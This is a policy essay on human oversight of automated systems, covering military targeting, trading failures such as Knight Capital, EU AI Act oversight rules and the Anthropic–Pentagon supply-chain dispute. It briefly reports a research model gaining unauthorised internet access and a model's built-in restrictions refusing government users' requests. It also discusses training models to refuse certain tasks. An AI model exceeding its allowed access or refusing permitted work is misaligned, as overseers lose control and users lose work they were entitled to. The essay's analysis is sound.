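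Another proposal is to plant known errors among the targets and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If a force planted 100 false targets and reviewers approved 50, it could be 95 percent confident that they miss between about 40 and 60 percent of errors of that kind. This measured rate could replace the invented one used earlier. Planted errors should also keep reviewers alert when genuine ones are rare. But none of the studies above tested the idea on military targeting. A hundred extra targets would also cut the review time for each of the original thousand from 29 minutes to 26, and the force would need a completely reliable way to remove every false target before an order reached a weapon.

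Finally, people could set limits in advance instead of approving each strike. Dear calls this having humans "before the loop", and the ICRC's limits on target, area and duration take a similar approach for different reasons. Navies have long used this approach in ship defences, but experiments on automation bias offer little evidence about it because their participants judge one case at a time. The Patriot shootdowns show the main danger, which is that conditions may stop matching the assumptions behind the limits. Somebody then has to notice and be able to stop the system.

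Limits can also protect human review. A commander could require 30 minutes of a reviewer's time for each building and cap the target list at what the staff can handle. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, the cap would be 960 buildings a day, nearly three times the average number of daily strikes in the Iran campaign. A second limit could bar attacks on a building until a reviewer had compared its record with a recent image. This would be easy to enforce because the software could block the target until someone attached the image.

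## Who pays when automation fails: companies and armed forces

An organisation that drops a human check saves time and wages immediately. If the automated system later fails, the loss may fall on the organisation or on somebody else. Advocates of speed can argue that organisations learn from such failures and bring back the checks they need. This is most plausible when whoever dropped the check also suffers the loss, which is often true of companies and less often of armed forces. Stock trading is a good test of the argument because computers already place orders far faster than anyone could approve them.

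### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a botched software update cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the day's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

One of Knight's programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. From then on, the function would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

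In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to Knight staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second.

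Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit. Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

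In military terms, Knight had people on the loop. Although the company was losing about $10 million a minute, they took 45 minutes to intervene, partly because Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a failing system.

According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have shown millions going out for 212 coming in. It also had no automatic stop tied to a firm-wide limit. None of these measures would have required a person to approve individual trades.

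Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, as SEC (2013) announced. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The penalty was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, which Knight also bore. The erroneous orders gave some other traders worse prices and others better ones.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million as the market opened on Monday. The loss led Knight to correct that system and add an item to a checklist. The firm did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did.

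### Trading pauses and automatic limits

The rule Knight broke was less than two years old. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010, six months after the "flash crash" of 6 May.

That afternoon an investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have managed the sale personally but instead used an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

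High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. But the algorithm responded to the rising volume by selling more, according to regulators' findings reported by CNNMoney (2010). If fast traders passed contracts among themselves and volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the algorithm's sales would rise from 900 a minute to 4,500, even though no investor had shown new interest in buying. The fall in prices spread from futures to shares, and the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in value.

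At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The algorithm was still selling six minutes later. The pause therefore seems to have worked before anyone had found the cause, and no committee could have decided on it in time. The pause did not cover individual shares, which had a separate crisis.

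Regulators then extended the idea to shares. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* records that the commission approved trial pauses for single stocks in June 2010 and, in May 2012, a mechanism that prevents trades in a stock after a large, sudden price move. A fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 halts the whole market for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes late in the day, and a fall of 20 percent halts trading until the next day. The November 2010 rule requires each broker to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders above a preset limit, before they reach the market.

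None of these rules brought back human approval of trades. Computers still trade at full speed, but within limits that people set beforehand and that take effect automatically. This supports the claim by advocates of speed that people can control a machine without approving every action. It also supports their critics' claim that somebody has to impose the limits.

An army could adopt the rule for brokers on its own. Its targeting software could stop when it nominates far more targets than usual, or when it orders more strikes than a commander has authorised. The market-wide pause is harder to copy, because it depends on an exchange that every order passes through and whose rules everyone accepts. Two navies in a disputed strait have no equivalent. Another difference is that money can compensate for most of the harm done by a mistaken trade.

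### The trader who overrode hundreds of warnings

Ten years after Knight, a trader in Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field, creating an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what followed in *Final Notice* (2024).

The software produced 711 warnings in one pop-up window, but the trader could see only 18 lines without scrolling. According to the Bank of England, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the rest. Another window then showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

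The hard blocks had already removed $248 billion. Other automatic controls stopped or suspended most of the rest, and the trading algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day. In the 14 minutes before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European stocks fell by about 4 percent. The team responsible for watching such orders did not raise the alarm. Another team emailed them 20 minutes after the cancellation.

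The incident usefully supplements the experiments on automation bias because it happened at work, to a professional with a financial reason to be careful. Human approval failed twice within moments, while limits that nobody could override prevented most of the damage. But a person eventually stopped the sale, which is a reason to keep someone able to intervene even when such limits are in place.

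Citigroup lost $48 million and paid the FCA a £27.8 million fine. Its New York desk had had a hard limit on the total size of such orders since May 2013, but the London desk had none. The company had known of the remedy for nine years without applying it everywhere, even though it would bear the loss itself.

### Cheaper customer service and faster coding

Outside trading, companies often automate to save on wages. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer-service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again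 so customers could always reach a human. The automation succeeded but went somewhat too far, and the company corrected it without intervention from a court or regulator.

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount for bereaved relatives after travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

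Sullivan, the West Point law professor, writes that companies using AI for customer service, hiring and content creation have all faced significant costs when the tools failed. That is true, but companies do not pay for all of their errors, though they pay for more of them than armies do. C$800 alone would not make an airline rethink anything, and any passenger who got the same wrong advice and did not complain lost the money. An applicant whom hiring software rejects unfairly may never learn the reason and so may never sue.

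AI developers are also automating their own work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed it. These engineers face much the same problem as a targeting cell, because the amount to check grows faster than the number of people checking. The company has a reason to find mistakes in the code because it can lose customers over them, but a flaw in a released product may also harm outsiders.

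OpenAI has shown that a company in a race can slow down. It paused training of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests. Both delays held OpenAI back while its competitors carried on. The pause lasted only eleven days, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept a long one.

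### What European law requires of companies

The European Union restricts automated decisions by law rather than relying on companies' self-interest. Its data protection law, the GDPR, generally bans decisions about people that a machine makes alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent or the needs of a contract. The European Commission has proposed replacing the general ban with a list of circumstances in which such decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects to moving away from the ban. Since contracts are already an exception, the change may affect who has to justify an automated decision more than what companies can do.

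The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires that people be able to oversee these systems while they are in use, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the act mentions by name. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

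The company that uses the system has duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A suspension rule like this would have helped Knight's engineers, who did not know when to disconnect.

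These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The original act would have applied in full by August 2027. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late and compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. These reasons suggest that civilian regulators face some of the same pressure as the Pentagon.

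When the duties do apply, they will require that overseers be able to intervene, but won't require evidence that those overseers catch errors. The Citigroup trader had the power to stop but clicked through the warnings.

None of this covers armed forces. The act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, justifies this partly on the grounds that international law is the more appropriate framework. The exemption also covers a civilian product when an army uses it, according to another passage of the preamble reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX. This makes it broader than the European Commission's summary, which describes it as covering systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security use. From December 2027, a bank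 that screens applicants with a language model will need a trained overseer. An army using the same model to rank targets would have no obligations under the act, though it would still be bound by the law of war.

### Why Sullivan calls military AI abnormal

Sullivan's article responds to the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, as electricity did, because institutions are cautious and mistakes have serious consequences. They treat military AI as an exception, and Sullivan explains why these constraints are weak there.

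Rivalry gives armed forces less reason to wait for proof that an AI tool works. A doctor who relies on an unproven tool may be liable for the harm, and usually loses little by waiting for better evidence. A commander who waits may face an enemy who has already adopted the tool. Since nobody knows how much AI will help, military planners prepare for the worst case, in which it helps the other side a great deal, so uncertainty leads them to adopt it sooner.

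Other people also bear much of the harm when armed forces fail. Taxpayers fund the failed weapons projects, and civilians suffer when a strike hits the wrong place. As a financial example, Sullivan cites contracts from mid-2025 with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, worth up to $200 million each, and argues that no business would accept losses on that scale. That seems too strong, because buying from several suppliers also insures against the failure of one, and large companies do it too. The argument is much more persuasive about civilians, who have no say in the decision and rarely any way to hold the army responsible.

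Finally, secrecy hides errors in military AI. A judge notices when a chatbot invents legal precedents, but the evidence of a targeting tool's error is usually classified. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep that evidence out of court, or rely on limits to its own liability. Officers are also under pressure to report success, so they may record a doubtful strike as a good one.

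American regulators issued preliminary findings on the flash crash twelve days after it happened and a full report in under five months, according to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the CFTC, which regulates futures trading. By contrast, the Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab school more than half a year after the strike. But the SEC took over fourteen months to publish its order on Knight, so slowness alone proves little. The important difference is that the SEC was independent of Knight and had no reason to protect it.

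### Errors that armies do pay for

Some military errors harm the force that makes them. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed the coalition's own aircrew, and troops in Ukraine relied on Switchblade drones that failed. In such cases, an army has as much reason as a trading firm to correct its errors, and often discovers them as quickly.

This weakens one of Sullivan's examples. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed body, runs a scheme called "Test in Ukraine", in which foreign companies try out weapons at the front and get feedback almost at once. Sullivan says the companies leave the risks to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. They do, but the soldiers belong to the side that chose to run the scheme, and their army loses a mission when a weapon fails. Ukraine has decided that faster improvement is worth those losses and has the information to reverse that decision, although the civilians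 near the front did not make it.

Whether a check is worth its cost to an organisation depends on how much of the potential loss the organisation would bear. Suppose a check costs $1 million a year and prevents a 1 percent annual chance (an invented figure) of a loss as large as Knight's, $460 million. An organisation that would bear the whole loss saves $4.6 million a year on average, so it should keep the check. An organisation that would bear only a fifth of the loss saves $920,000 on average, less than the check costs, so it does better by dropping it. The fraction of the loss an organisation bears corresponds to the leader's share of accident costs in the two-state game.

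Armed forces probably bear only a small share of the harm when targeting software fails. Taking time to check a target may get the commander's own troops killed, while a mistaken strike usually kills foreigners and may never come to light. A commander who cares most about the troops, as commanders should, will therefore see nearly all the harm that checking causes but only part of the harm that comes from not checking.

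Sullivan's argument is therefore strongest for software that recommends targets on enemy territory, and weakest for equipment that soldiers rely on for their own survival. Even there, experience will not correct every fault. Knight and Citigroup had strong financial reasons to prevent their losses, and both had seen evidence of the weakness beforehand. In each case, an outside regulator with access to the company's records and the power to publish was needed to explain to everyone else what had gone wrong.

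## Can AI suppliers limit how armies use their models?

Companies can have a reason to limit military AI even when they aren't legally liable for the harm it does. Their engineers may refuse to work on weapons, and customers or investors may not want to be associated with such work. A supplier under this pressure can turn down the work or write limits into the contract, which gives the army another set of rules to comply with.

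### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, objecting to the company's part in Project Maven. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. The protest did not stop Maven, which continued with other contractors.

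Google dropped both exclusions in February 2025. In its revised principles, it promised appropriate human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". These commitments would allow most of what the Pentagon's own policy allows. Later that year Google won one of the Pentagon's large AI contracts.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic wanted to keep working for the military within limits. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using the company's model, Claude, in 2024. The terms for defence users were looser than the commercial ones. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of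 Americans.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then made "any lawful use" a condition of every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

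On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

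Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase out its use. Hegseth then barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The Iran war began the following day. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise targets in the first 24 hours. American forces were therefore relying on a product that their leaders had just called a security risk. This did not break either of Anthropic's limits, because people still approved the strikes. The contract term covered weapons that act without a person, and it did not require reviewers to spend a set time on each target or check a second source. The campaign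 would probably have looked much the same if the Pentagon had accepted the term.

### Two courts disagree

A four-page memo by Michael was the basis for the formal designation of 3 March. In it, he argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, that it wanted a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. The next morning he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

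Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Anthropic had said that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it off or see what users type, and Lin found no evidence to contradict this. The government's lawyers stopped relying on the risk of such interference and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a corrupted update. They also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

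Lin ruled that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them, and that Hegseth had no authority to order defence contractors to boycott the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The other law, from 2018, also covers security risks in the government's supply chain. Challenges to its use went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

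On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

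The two courts also gave different weight to similar facts. Katsas noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In California, the government's main example was a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version. Lin found that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. In Lin's account, what appears to be the same dispute began with an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. If Lin is right, neither incident is good evidence that Anthropic would obstruct a military operation.

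On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the case was still open. The September ruling leaves Claude barred from the Pentagon's systems, including those its contractors run, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with federal agencies and contractors.

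### Who decides what is lawful

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elects the people who write a company's terms of service. Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier becoming essential to operations and then reserving control over lawful uses of its product.

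There is also a practical argument against supplier limits. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A ship's crew with 25 seconds before a missile hits would not have time to call. If eight suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, planners would also have to track which model had done which part of the work.

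The fear of a corrupted update is reasonable too, because a model's behaviour comes from training that the buyer did not see. Lin answered that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. But the Pentagon has few evaluators, so this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. The same problem applies to every supplier, which is a reason to hire more testers rather than to single out Anthropic.

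Anthropic argued, first, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company that trained a model has good reason to know how it fails, and it can set a safety limit without trying to control the military, just as an aircraft manufacturer does when it sets a maximum safe speed. But a pilot can exceed that speed in an emergency, whereas Anthropic wanted a ban. Amodei also based the argument on what "today's technology" can do, so it will weaken as models become more reliable, and they are improving quickly.

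Anthropic's second argument, that the law has not kept up with AI, becomes stronger as models improve. For example, American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could use such records to follow a few people, but a model might combine them with other data to follow millions. Each purchase might be legal even though the result would be mass surveillance. The Pentagon's promise to use AI only lawfully is also less reassuring because it writes some of the rules itself. Many of the American limits on autonomous weapons are in its own directive, which Trump told it to revise.

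The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, an American radio station. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon little at the time. But if a later official had changed the policy, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's agreement as well.

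Congress could settle much of this dispute by writing the limits into law, so that neither a company nor the Pentagon set them alone. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, recommends this in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). A Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would enact some limits, but Arms Control Today notes that its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

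### From one supplier to eight

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The two reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. OpenAI had just won business that Anthropic was losing, so his opinion is weak evidence about how good the safeguards are.

Since 1 May, the Pentagon has authorised eight suppliers for its most highly classified networks. They have presumably accepted "any lawful use" of their models, because Hegseth's January order requires it. In February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

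A supplier's refusal has less effect when the Pentagon can buy from others. Suppose each supplier independently has a 90 percent chance of insisting on a particular limit. With one supplier, the Pentagon would have to accept the limit 90 percent of the time. With eight, it would have to accept the limit only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸), because otherwise it could turn to a supplier that did not insist. If each supplier had a 50 percent chance of insisting, the figure for eight would fall to 0.4 percent.

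Real suppliers do not decide independently. A public scandal might make all eight more cautious, and punishing one might make the other seven more compliant. A sole supplier can delay or prevent a use it objects to by refusing, but when there are eight, a refusal by one mostly sends the work to a competitor. An executive who sincerely worries about autonomous weapons could then reasonably decide that it is better to stay and argue for safeguards, though anyone who wants the contract also has a motive to reach that conclusion.

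A supplier that refuses still has some leverage if its model is much better than the others. Even after the ban, officials remained interested in Anthropic's next model, Mythos, which is good at finding security flaws in software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei had productive talks about it at the White House in April, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily do without any one of them, but it still loses whatever only that company can do.

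### Contracts under NSPM-11

Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy in June with a national security memorandum (NSPM-11). It requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can do this for default or for convenience, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). An agency can terminate for default if the supplier has broken the contract, and this can hurt the supplier's chances of winning other work. It can terminate for convenience without a breach, but then it normally owes the supplier some payment for work already done.

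The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the instruction as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that one refusal should not be enough, but officials will decide what counts. The firm mentions no waiver process for a supplier whose limits an agency finds acceptable. An agency that wanted to keep such a supplier would probably have to argue that the supplier's conduct did not amount to a pattern.

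NSPM-11 also requires contract clauses to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the government is using. Nguyen interprets this as a ban on such changes without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is sensible for wartime software, and Anthropic already seems to comply, since it has no access to the models it has delivered. The Pentagon could therefore protect itself against a wartime shutdown without demanding "any lawful use".

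Anthropic's contract terms were also weak because it could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. It would have learned of a breach only from a leak, an official or another contractor. A supplier that wanted a firmer limit could train the model to refuse certain tasks. But a refusal looks like a malfunction to a user in the middle of an operation, and officials might treat it as a forbidden way of preventing use of the model.

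Kane and Chaudhry think it is wrong in several ways to leave such policy decisions to companies. But they warn that the memorandum gives the Pentagon an incentive to choose suppliers that impose fewer limits, while it cannot independently check what any of them deliver. Because the Pentagon has few testers of its own, it benefits when a supplier warns that a model is unreliable. It may hear fewer such warnings if companies expect to lose contracts for insisting on them.

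### Staff, customers and the largest buyer

Staff opinion still favours restraint, as it did at Google in 2018. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Former military leaders, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians also filed in its support. Fifteen briefs in the appeal supported Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supported the government. Anthropic still lost that round, so such support may help a company recruit and keep engineers without protecting its contracts.

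Customers pushed in the other direction. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Investors raised similar concerns. These customers and investors were afraid of losing government work, though they may have had no objection to Anthropic's ethics.

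The Pentagon's power over Anthropic came mainly from its influence over other companies. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the contract's annual value. The threatened loss was so large mainly because Hegseth had told other companies to cut their ties with Anthropic too. Anthropic had an interest in giving a high estimate, but the government did not rebut it, though its lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen since then. Lin attributed that rise to her injunction.

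Suppliers' freedom to refuse therefore depends heavily on which of these punishments the courts allow. Everyone in the case agreed that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. A large company can survive losing $100 million a year, and some might accept that loss to keep their engineers, but few could afford to lose every customer that also works for the military. Lin's ruling removes the wider threat for now. The September ruling restores part of it, and the trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that, if the ruling stands, American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

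## Do written rules hold when speed is rewarded?

If suppliers cannot hold the Pentagon to limits, only the Pentagon's own rules and whatever Congress adds remain. The main rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09. Some of the officials who apply it also have orders to make the armed forces adopt AI faster, so the directive is a good test of whether an institution can follow its own rules.

### How a weapon gets approved

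Under the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous drone that searches an area for a certain model of tank and attacks any it finds, for example, must pass two reviews, one before formal development and one before any unit uses it. Three senior officials must approve it each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

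In the first review, the officials examine the design and the plans. The drone must be able to finish its attack within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator what to do. The designers must have accounted for the risk to anything that is not a target. The officials also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests.

In the second review, they check that testers have tried the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's likely countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. They also check that its operators have adequate training and that somebody will watch for changes in conditions that could make it fail.

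Many weapons do not need this senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to choose their own targets. So are operator-supervised weapons, like the Phalanx gun, that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. These defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that shoot at objects, so a sentry gun that selected people as targets would need a review. Non-lethal systems that act only against equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt. All exempt weapons must still be tested and meet the standard of human judgment.

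A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, quoted by Vincent, said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". But the senior review is unlikely to be what slows counter-drone weapons down, because most of them probably qualify as defensive.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or software like Maven, so it would not require senior review of a program that chose enemy computers and attacked them without human approval.

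The procedure also covers changes to existing weapons. A commander may not switch a drone like the Altius to autonomous use unless senior officials have approved that use, even if the switch takes only a new instruction. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. If its software changes every few months, how often it is reviewed depends largely on what officials count as substantial.

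The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any one of the four officials who carry it out. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a substitute check. But the waiver covers only the senior review. The duties to test the weapon, have lawyers review it and design it for human judgment are in other sections and still apply.

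The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees of Congress about each waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The air campaign in Iran lasted 38 days, so notice of a waiver could arrive when most of a similar campaign is over. The Pentagon also doesn't have to send an update if it extends a waiver beyond the period it first gave, and Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to close this gap.

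### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, though many people believe it does. It sets out how to get approval for autonomous weapons, which would be unnecessary if it banned them.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains this as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who assesses an area and then launches a tank-hunting drone could meet that standard without approving any individual attack.

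In June 2026 a Pentagon official gave a different account in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying the Pentagon maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is true only if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop. Most readers would take it as a promise that a person approves every strike, but the directive contains no such promise. A defence secretary could field the tank-hunting drone, with the required approvals, and still comply with the directive.

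The directive has some specific testing rules for AI in weapons, although NOTUS also reports that it lacks such rules for AI. Testers must check that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data, and they must test it again after changes. These rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, so on paper they cover the fast-track programmes that the independent testing office mostly does not oversee.

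### The missing revision

Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. It already contained the standard of appropriate human judgment and the senior review. The 2023 revision kept both, added the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, created a working group to support the reviewers, and exempted weapons that defend drones. Michael Horowitz, who worked on that revision, told NOTUS that it was meant to be adaptable to new technologies.

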